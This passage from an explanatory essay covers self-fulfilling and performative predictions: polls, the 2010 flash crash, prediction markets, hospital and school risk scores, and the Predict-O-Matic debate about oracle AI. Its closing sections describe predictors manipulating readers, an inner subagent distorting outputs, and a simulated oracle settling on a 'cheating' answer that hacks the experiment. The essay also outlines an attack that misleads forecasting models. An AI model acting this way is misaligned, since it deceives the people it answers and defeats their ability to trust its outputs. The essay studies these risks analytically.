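If the pollster publishes the private figure of 52%, the result is 52.6% and the forecast is wrong. Setting f(p) = p gives 0.7p = 37, so the correct public forecast is about 52.9%. With an underdog effect of the same size, the 0.3 becomes −0.3 and the correct public forecast is about 51.5%. In both cases the pollster can publish an accurate number, which Morgenstern had thought impossible.

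The same formula shows how a wrong forecast can still bring about the event it predicts. If the pollster publishes 43%, A gets 49.9% and loses. The forecast is nearly seven points too low, but a headline saying that A will lose is correct. The headline also meets Merton's condition, because A would have won if nobody had published a forecast.

Only one forecast is correct if each published point moves the result by less than a point. If each published point instead moves the result by 1.5 points, until the candidate has all the votes or none, forecasts of 0%, 46% and 100% are all correct. The 46% forecast is as unstable as the founder's 80%, because publishing 47% would give a result of 47.5%, and a pollster who used each result as the next forecast would move further and further from 46%. Real electorates presumably don't react this strongly, but depositors in a bank run might.

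### Jumps, surprises and unknown readers

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity, and Harel collects several of their objections. Votes come in whole numbers, so in a town with ten voters a candidate's share can take only eleven values. Pollsters round their figures, and voters ignore the decimals. Shoppers may treat $39.99 and $40 as very different prices. Harel concludes that a correct public prediction may be impossible in many such cases and that each one has to be examined separately.

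The objection about whole votes doesn't matter much in a large election. With a million voters, one vote changes the share by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and no pollster claims to be that precise. Rounding is also harmless in the example above, since publishing 53% leads to a result of 52.9%, which rounds to 53%.

Larger jumps in people's reactions can leave no correct forecast, but only if a higher forecast can lead to a lower result. Suppose a candidate gets 56% if the published forecast is below 55%, and only 53% otherwise, because supporters then think the race is won and stay at home. A forecast of 56% would produce 53%, and a forecast of 53% would produce 56%, so no forecast is correct. If higher forecasts never lead to lower results, a theorem of Tarski's, which Heitzig uses for oracles that report a range of probabilities, guarantees at least one correct forecast, however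 large the jumps. The reactions behind bank runs and bandwagons meet this condition.

Harel has two further objections that don't depend on the shape of the curve. First, people can react in ways nobody could have foreseen. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly works out that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, but the published warning prompts an engineer to invent one that can. Second, people can deliberately try to make the forecast false. In both cases the forecaster may have no reaction function to work with.

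The forecaster has to know the reaction function, even when it is well behaved. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that a correct public forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. In the poll example, if the pollster publishes 52.9% on the assumption that each point adds 0.3 points, but each point really adds only 0.1, the result is about 52.3% and the forecast is off by nearly 0.6 points. Publishing the uncorrected 52% would have given 52.2%, an error of 0.2 points.

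*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates the original result as holding only in principle, and for "most cases" of self-defeating predictions. So the theorem refutes the claim that public forecasts of social events must be wrong, but doesn't show that forecasters can usually get them right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining.

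The solution from 1954 is also part of the problem for oracles, because it requires the pollster to be consequence-aware, in the sense introduced earlier. To publish 52.9% instead of 52%, the pollster has to predict how readers will respond and choose the number accordingly. If only one public forecast would be correct, an accurate pollster has to publish that one, but if three would be correct, the pollster can decide who wins by choosing among them and still be perfectly accurate.

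### How forecasts affect voters

Experiments suggest that polls influence how people vote. Dahlgaard et al., in *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, ran a large survey experiment on a representative sample of Danes and found evidence of a bandwagon effect, in which voters tend to move towards parties that are doing well. They also cite recent studies designed to test cause and effect in the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany, all of which found the same tendency.

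Forecasts can also affect whether people vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts that give each candidate's probability of winning, which became prominent in US elections before 2016. The same polls can produce a vote share and a chance of winning that look very different. In their first experiment, they showed 4,151 Americans a made-up Senate race in which a candidate with an expected 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. Participants saw the expected vote share, the chance of winning or both. On average, people who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave about the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

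The second experiment was a game with 1,171 players and real costs. Each player began with $15 and played five rounds. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned players to one of two teams, then showed them a forecast of the vote and of each team's chance of winning. The forecast was supposedly based on a poll of the players but was actually random. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Since winning was worth $4 more than losing, voting made financial sense only if a player had more than a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote, which is likely only in an almost perfect tie.

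Players didn't calculate this strictly, but they did vote less when the forecast was more one-sided. A chance of winning 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the forecast vote share, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, which made an effect harder to detect.

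They also found no evidence that it mattered whether a player's team was ahead or behind. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, turnout falls but the result stays the same, so the forecast influences people without fulfilling or defeating itself. To change the result, it has to discourage one side more than the other. Westwood and colleagues argue that this may have happened in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump. The websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected the winner to win "by quite a bit". Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so the forecasts defeated themselves if they kept enough of her supporters at home.

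This is possible, but a game played for a few dollars can't establish it. Many people vote out of a sense of duty, which the game mostly leaves out, and the evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. They also cite field experiments in which telling people by phone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, while sending postcards had no detectable effect. Polls can help the leading candidate by creating a bandwagon or hurt them by making supporters complacent, and the balance may differ from one election to the next. So even the sign of the 0.3 in the poll example is uncertain for any real election.

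Forecasts can also influence other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and at about 8:15 p.m. its live forecast gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. On PredictIt, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. The price for a Republican House rose above 50%. Yields on US government bonds also rose briefly, by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought this was unlikely to be chance, because little else was happening and the only open market was in Britain, where it was one in the morning. Some traders may have been reacting to the same partial counts rather than to the forecast. But if the forecast did move them, imagining a world without FiveThirtyEight's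 model would also require imagining different prices on PredictIt.

FiveThirtyEight's model and an opinion poll both only answer questions, so they fit the usual description of an oracle quite well. Their effects on voters depend partly on how their results are presented. A publisher who replaces "55% of the vote" with "an 87% chance" changes what readers expect without changing the model.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

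*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the flash crash as its example of a modern system producing a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doesn't explain how the crash fits. According to *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025), the crash wiped nearly $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and the market took roughly half an hour to recover. *Gradual loss of control*, an entry in the AI risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, summarises the official finding as one very large sell order followed by selling from high-speed trading programs.

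The official account is a joint report from September 2010 by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its sequence of events is roughly this:

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.
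2. A program carried out the sale. It aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or of how long the sale took.
3. High-speed trading firms bought some of these contracts and then sold them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in many new buyers.
4. Because its target was a share of the volume, the fund's program sold faster as the volume rose.
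5. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares had a separate collapse at about the same time, as firms that normally stood ready to buy withdrew from the market.

The best-known rival account emphasizes deliberate deception. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with "spoofing", or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. They argued that his sell orders had contributed to the market's imbalance on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but specialists disagree about how much his orders mattered. The two accounts could both be partly right, since false orders could have weakened the market before the fund's sale overwhelmed it.

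It isn't obvious that anything in the official sequence of events was a prediction. The fund's program didn't make one. It measured how much other people had just traded and sold a fixed proportion of that amount, and it would have done the same if prices had been rising. It contributed to the crash through a feedback loop, in which trading led to more trading.

The high-speed firms are a harder case. A firm may sell contracts because it holds more than its limit allows, which doesn't require a view about prices. It may also sell because its program estimates that the price is about to drop, and if many programs do this, the price does drop. The spoofing explanation depends on such estimates, because a large sell order that its owner means to cancel can lower the price only if other traders see it and expect a fall. Even then, the programs were predicting the next small move, not a crash.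 The crash would have resulted from many of these predictions, each helping to make the next one come true.

Whether those estimates count as self-fulfilling predictions depends on the definition. King and Mertens allow the same system to make a prediction and act on it, with no person involved, so a program that forecasts a fall and sells would qualify. Harel requires agents who react to something they believe, and accepts that robots or advanced AI systems could in principle be such agents. It would be hard to argue that a trading program from 2010 believed anything. Philosophers had a similar disagreement decades earlier. According to Grunberg, Adolf Grünbaum argued that reflexive predictions also occur in the natural sciences, and gave the example of a fire-control system, a machine that aims guns and obeys only natural laws.

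The flash crash is therefore a weak example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and according to the official account, a large part of it involved no prophecy. None of the programs was an oracle in the usual sense, since they all placed trades. A definition of "oracle" that covers any automated system able to set off a crash would include the fund's selling program, which predicts nothing. Leaving that program out of an imagined world wouldn't remove any forecasts, but it could change prices there considerably.

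Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, describe a hypothetical crash in which a prediction clearly does play the central part. They argue that somebody could use many small manipulations of share prices to mislead financial forecasting models into predicting a crash, and that the prediction would then cause one. They expect such an attack to be hard to detect, because the models' predictions would come true. This fits even Merton's strict definition, because the prediction is false when the models make it and the crash then looks like proof that they were right.

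### Betting on whether someone will find a partner

Hudson and Treutlein's other real example is much smaller. It consists of two prediction markets, each on whether a named person would find a partner, one for research and the other for romance. They suggest that a high price could make the person look desirable, while a low one could hint at a hidden flaw. Either price might affect whether potential partners get in touch, and therefore how the market resolves.

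Hudson and Treutlein offer this as a possibility and don't show that anyone's decision changed. Most potential partners may never look at the market. Some might react the other way and assume that a person with a very high price is about to be taken. But if the price works as they suggest, it changes traders' incentives.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain person finds a partner by the end of the year, and the person's chance is 60% if the price is above 40 cents and 20% otherwise. Both 20 cents and 60 cents are then accurate prices. A trader who finds the price at 20 cents could keep buying until it reaches 60, paying about 40 cents per contract on average. The higher price raises the person's chance to 60%, so each contract is now worth 60 cents and the trader expects to gain about 20 cents on each. In an ordinary market, where the chance stays at 20% whatever the price, the same purchases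 would lose about 20 cents each. That expected loss normally discourages people from pushing a price away from the real probability.

A trader can also profit here by pushing the price down. If the price is 60 cents, the trader could sell contracts until it falls to 20, receiving about 40 cents on average for contracts that are now worth 20. The market would look accurate whether the price was pushed up or down, and the price it reached could depend on who had more money to spend. A friend of the person might buy for reasons other than profit.

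The market publishes a number in reply to a question, and people decide what to do about it. Unlike the programs in the flash crash, the market itself doesn't trade anything. In that respect it is more like an oracle than those programs are, even if all its traders are human.

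## Risk scores in hospitals and schools

Risk scores are much simpler predictors than markets or trading programs. A typical one uses a few facts about a person, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of an event such as a heart attack. It only answers a question, so it fits the usual definition of an oracle as well as an opinion poll does, though few people would call it one. The score can also change the outcome it predicts. In the original paper on performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it judges likely to default on a loan, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

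### A model that changes its own data

Developers normally assume that the source of their data stays the same whichever machine learning model they build. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses the model with those settings. D is the counterpart of the reaction function for a single forecast. The fixed-point proofs of 1954 dealt with one public number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, whereas a risk model gives each person a separate score.

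A model can now be the best available in two ways. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D.

- A model θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′. No other model would do better on the data that this one produces.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′. No other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce.

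The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, which this example recasts as bank loans with invented numbers. A bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If it treats everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B default. Its model has a single setting, θ, and forecasts a default rate of 50% + θ for group A and 50% − θ for group B. The bank sets interest rates based on these forecasts, which raises group A's default rate by 0.2θ and lowers group B's by the same amount. The results for group A are below, and those for group B mirror them.

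| Forecast for group A | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (the rate under equal treatment) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is a fixed point. The optimal forecast is exaggerated, like the newspaper AI's forecast of a 97% chance of a bank run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such cases by dividing a model's performance into learning, which means fitting the data as they are, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. On the applicants that the stable model produces, a forecast of 83.3% has an error of 0.194, which is higher than the stable model's. It does better overall only because it pushes more of group A into default and more of group B out of it. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether the borrowers are better off.

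Developers who have never heard of performative prediction still tend to end up at the stable model, because when a model becomes less accurate, they retrain it on recent data and put it back into use. If the bank starts with a forecast of 70%, it sees 74% of group A default and changes the forecast to 74%. Further retraining moves the forecast to 74.8%, then 74.96%, approaching 75%. A model with one adjustable number has no representation of the bank or its customers and no preference for any outcome, but retraining still takes it to a self-fulfilling prediction.

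Retraining doesn't always converge like this. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state as ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings, and β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that curve. Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 in the loan example. If the data shift too much in response to the settings, retraining can move away from a stable model, as in the invented election where each published point moved the result by 1.5 points.

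Under these conditions there is also only one stable model, so there is no need to choose among several. A hospital that treats only patients with scores above a cutoff can violate the conditions, because a tiny change in a score near the cutoff can change whether the patient is treated.

A stable model can also be far from the optimal one and have a much higher error, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Its developers may never find out, because the data it produces give them no reason to change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. Such predictors can be harmful in medicine, and the paper raises the question of whether they are valuable.

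### Better rankings and worse survival

Doctors often judge a prediction model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

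*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep a good AUC while harming patients. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and the hospital stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited from it, while the patients who still receive it don't.

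The paper gives no survival rates, so these figures are invented. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and gives radiotherapy only to those whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Radiotherapy doesn't change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Model's prediction | Survival before the model | Survival after |
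|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because using it has made the two groups more different. Increases of this size don't require extreme assumptions. When van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues varied the treatment effects in a numerical experiment, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

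They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This is looser than the definition used so far, because it only requires the model to rank patients at least as well as before. The forecast of 40% in the example is wrong after deployment, since only 20% survive. Their definition also covers a model whose use changes nobody's outcome, because its AUC stays the same.

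A rising AUC doesn't always indicate harm. It means that the groups have moved apart, which can happen because the patients with good prospects do better or because the others do worse. To tell which, one has to know how doctors treated patients before the model arrived. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or nobody:

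| Before the model | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, a falling AUC is a good sign. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks, so their outcomes differ less from everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was helping patients. The table is less reliable for real hospitals, which rarely treat everyone or nobody, and the paper recommends it only for looking back at models that doctors adopted without a proper test.

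### Retraining can hide the harm

Calibration is a better warning sign than ranking in this example. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model stops being calibrated as soon as the hospital uses it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding on treatment. A loss of calibration therefore shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show that the model is harmful, because a beneficial model loses calibration too.

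The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. In the cancer example, a model retrained on the new records predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital goes on withholding radiotherapy from these patients, and 20% of them survive. The model is now calibrated, has an AUC of 0.71 and is performatively stable. But no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy under the new policy, so the new records no longer show what the treatment could do for them.

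A lower cutoff allows two stable models. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital treats them and 40% survive. If the model predicts 20%, the hospital doesn't treat them and 20% survive. Both models are accurate, like the 80% and 30% forecasts of event A. Which one the hospital gets depends on whether its old records come from treated or untreated patients. Although the model is only a lookup table with two entries, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive under the first version than under the second.

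Intensive care units could have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a rule that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If a model estimates that people who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, their survival may worsen because they can't have ECMO. If better machines later made ECMO worthwhile for them, the hospital wouldn't notice, because it would no longer be using ECMO on these patients.

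These cases are all hypothetical, but *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a real pneumonia model that had the opposite problem. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them intensive care and most had recovered. Sending them home would probably have made the forecast false. The prediction was correct for patients who received intensive care, but doctors wanted to use it to decide whether to give that care.

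### Measuring and correcting the effect

Testing a model on new patients doesn't solve this. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) point out that such a cancer model would pass whether or not doctors used it during the test. Patients with fast-growing tumours would have the shorter survival that the model predicts even if doctors didn't use it, and their survival would be shorter still if doctors did. Both papers recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to some groups of clinicians but not others and compares how their patients fare. This is a little like the erased rounds of a counterfactual oracle, because some clinicians work without the predictions, but the trial measures patients' survival instead of the model's accuracy.

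*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) separates the effect of introducing a model from the effect of retraining it. It notes that the 2020 framework compares deployed models only with one another, so it can't express the effect of having a model at all. The paper also studies a baseline predictor, which estimates what would happen without the system. Under the paper's assumptions, developers can keep estimating this after deployment by combining the new outcomes with earlier records, even if those records lack outcomes.

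Of the methods in ordinary statistics, the baseline predictor is the closest to an oracle that is asked what would happen if it did not exist. In the cancer example, it would keep predicting 40% for fast-growing tumours, whatever the hospital did. The original model made the same prediction, which leads the hospital to withhold the treatment because it is below the 50% cutoff. A consequence-blind predictor can therefore do harm even though it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

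The doctors need a separate prediction for each treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues call these "predictions under interventions". For fast-growing tumours, the predictions would be 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For slow-growing tumours, they would be 60% either way. These figures don't change when the doctor acts on them, because each already assumes a particular decision.

Such predictions are hard to get from ordinary records, because doctors have reasons for treating some people and not others. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. For one smoker, it estimates a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. The medication probably isn't raising her risk. People who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't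 include. Randomized trials avoid this problem but are often too small to give reliable predictions for many kinds of patient.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gives some idea of how much difference an accurate risk score can make. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department used it to predict whether middle school students would finish high school on time, based on more than 40 facts about each student. School staff could see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year, and the department recommended that schools look at them first.

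*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on four cohorts totaling about 215,000 students. The labels sorted students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and use was highest in poorer districts, where graduation rates were lower.

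If schools help the students a warning like this identifies, more of them should graduate than the warning suggests. To find out whether this happened, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The department labeled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below a cutoff of 78.5%. Students whose totals fall within a point of the cutoff on either side are nearly alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

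| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. An effect of nearly five points would be substantial for the students concerned, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But if every high-risk student gained 4.8 points, Wisconsin's graduation rate would rise by only about half a point. The design also measures only the effect of the label on students near a cutoff, so it can't show what would have happened if the schools had never had DEWS.

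The scores were badly calibrated, understating students' chances of graduating by much more than successful warnings could explain. White students with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, and a five-point effect from the warnings would explain only a small part of that 45-point gap. Non-White students who graduated at the same rate had scores of about 60%. A school that helped students in order from the lowest score to the highest would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

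The effect may have been small because the schools didn't know how to act on the warnings or couldn't afford to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether the schools' help was ineffective or most students never got any.

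Schools may also have learned little from the scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. The 11% of students rated least likely to graduate had a graduation rate of 61% under the first model and 68% under the second. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so the researchers argue that the same spending would help either group about as much. Five schools out of more than 500 accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that predictions from school and district data were equally reliable and easier to act on.

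### Who acts on the score

A prediction can also be influential without being informative. King and Mertens describe a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact they had picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others, presumably because their teachers treated them differently. Later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of this effect. If the effect is real, a random list of names changed children's results, whereas it is still unclear whether Wisconsin's accurate scores changed anything.

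So a predictor's complexity and accuracy are poor guides to its influence. The tumour model is harmless if doctors use it only to decide who should be offered psychological support, one of the uses that van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues suggest for ordinary prediction models. The same model becomes dangerous when the hospital adopts a rule that bases treatment on the predictions.

This makes it risky to define oracles as powerful or sophisticated predictors. Suppose someone asks an oracle what share of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive in a world without oracles. If the tumour model counts as an oracle, the imagined hospital has no model, treats everyone, and 40% survive. If the model is too simple to count, the hospital still uses it, and 20% survive. DEWS is far more elaborate, with new models for every grade each year, but leaving it out of the imagined world might change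 almost nothing.

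## A predictor built without goals: the Predict-O-Matic debate

If neither complexity nor accuracy separates oracles from other predictors, perhaps having a goal does. A system that has accuracy as a goal compares the answers it could give and picks the one that will score best once people have reacted, while a system that merely predicts fits patterns to past data and extends them to the next case. This boundary would make the score-maximising newspaper AI an oracle and exclude the hospital's table of survival rates. It would also focus the definition on manipulation, since a system that never evaluates the effects of its answers can't choose an answer for those effects.

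Much of the debate about this distinction goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published in 2019.

### The story

The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional machine that answers questions about the future and keeps adjusting itself to reduce its errors. In the story, an intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist disagree about what it will do. Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) picks out four problems from the story and looks for real cases of each.

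One concern is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The intern points out that several answers to a question could each come true if the machine gave it, so the machine will somehow have to choose between them. Another concern is that a machine built to reduce errors might make the world more regular. The story recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error."

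The economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where the danger is reversed because people profit from surprises. Suppose a market pays traders for how much they improve its logarithmic score. A trader who can make an event certain earns ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 by betting on it first when the market gives it a 10% chance, but only about 0.11 when the market gives it 90%. Sempere describes a mild real case. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster published a poll, apparently fake, showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The next day, the PredictIt price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited, although one political scientist who looked into it thought the pollster mainly wanted to troll the press.

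Demski suggests that something similar could happen inside the machine. If the learning process credits whichever part corrects an error, a part could gain credit by causing errors and then correcting them. Demski calls this a speculative conjecture.

The last problem is unwanted agency. At the end of the story, the narrator is a cluster of connections inside the machine, and this cluster has learned to think strategically. It sometimes distorts the output for its own purposes, but its predictions are useful enough that the learning process keeps it. Demski doesn't endorse any of the characters' theories, and meant the ending partly as a sign that none of them was right.

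### Training that ignores its own influence

The mathematician in the story responds to most of these fears by arguing that ordinary training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened, and never rewards it for changing what happens.

The reply is easiest to see in the formula for the training step. If a forecast is x and the outcome is y, the squared error is (x − y)². Training treats y as given and moves x in the direction that lowers the error, which depends on the slope 2(x − y). Now suppose that the forecast influences the outcome, so that y = f(x). The true slope of the error is then

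2(x − f(x))(1 − f′(x)),

where f′(x) is how much the outcome moves for each unit of change in the forecast. Ordinary training leaves out the last factor, so no forecast gets credit for having moved the outcome.

The mathematician is therefore right about the incentive. But this kind of training stops changing the forecast only at a fixed point, where x = f(x). Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* is named after this result. A stop-gradient is an instruction in training code to treat some quantity as a constant, even if it depends on the system's output.

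Stuart Armstrong, who helped devise the counterfactual oracle, simulated a predictor of this kind. At each step, the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and then observes an outcome. The average outcome for each announcement is:

- 2x + 2, if x is −1 or less
- x + 1, if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3, if x is 1 or more

The fixed points are −2 and 4. Outcomes also vary randomly around the average for each announcement. The standard deviation is 0 for announcements below −2.5, 1 for those between −2.5 and 1, and equal to the announcement for those above 1. Armstrong also added a tiny range around 2.5 where the error is zero, to represent cheating, such as hacking the experiment or tricking the person who reads the answer.

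Armstrong called the first oracle "deluded" because it takes no account of its influence. It starts with a random number, then outputs the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. It converged to 4 in 69.3% of the runs and got stuck at −5 in the other 30.7%.

These proportions roughly match the shape of the curve. Near −2, announcing −1.9 leads to an average outcome of −1.8, and announcing −2.1 leads to −2.2, so forecasts move away from −2 on either side. Seven-tenths of the possible starting points are above −2, and forecasts that start there tend to climb to 4. Announcing 4.1 leads to an average of about 3.9, so forecasts near 4 move back toward it. Forecasts that start below −2 fall until they reach the lower limit.

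Neither result is accurate. At 4 the forecast is right on average, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, so the expected squared error is 16. At −5 the outcome is always −8, so the squared error is 9. Without the lower limit, the forecasts would have kept falling and the errors would have grown without bound. The lowest error possible without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5, where the outcome is about −3 and hardly varies. The oracle doesn't reach it because its rule never compares one announcement's error with another's. Its errors were smaller early in training than after it settled.

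Armstrong also tested oracles that do make this comparison. They spend 1,000 steps trying every option on a list, then stick to the one with the lowest average error.

| Oracle | Where it ended up | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| Compares the 11 whole numbers | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| Compares 101 numbers, 0.1 apart | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |

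So a goal does make a difference. Only an oracle that searches for low error settles on cheating, and only if it has enough options to find the cheating answer. But the averaging oracle influences the outcome just as much. Outcomes average 4 in most of its runs because it announces 4.

Armstrong once thought that a predictor fitted only to past data would almost never produce a manipulative answer. He argued that a message that tricks its reader stops working if it is changed slightly, so gradual adjustment would have no partly successful versions to improve on. He later withdrew this argument because there are more gradual ways to arrive at manipulation.

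A predictor like this can also make completely accurate forecasts for the wrong reasons. In another of Armstrong's examples, a forecast of x leads to an outcome of 1.5x − x³, which has stable fixed points at about 0.71 and −0.71. Suppose the predictor happens to have seen high outcomes in even-numbered hours and low ones in odd-numbered hours. It may conclude that the hour matters, and forecast 0.71 in even hours and −0.71 in odd ones. Every forecast then comes true, which seems to confirm its false theory.

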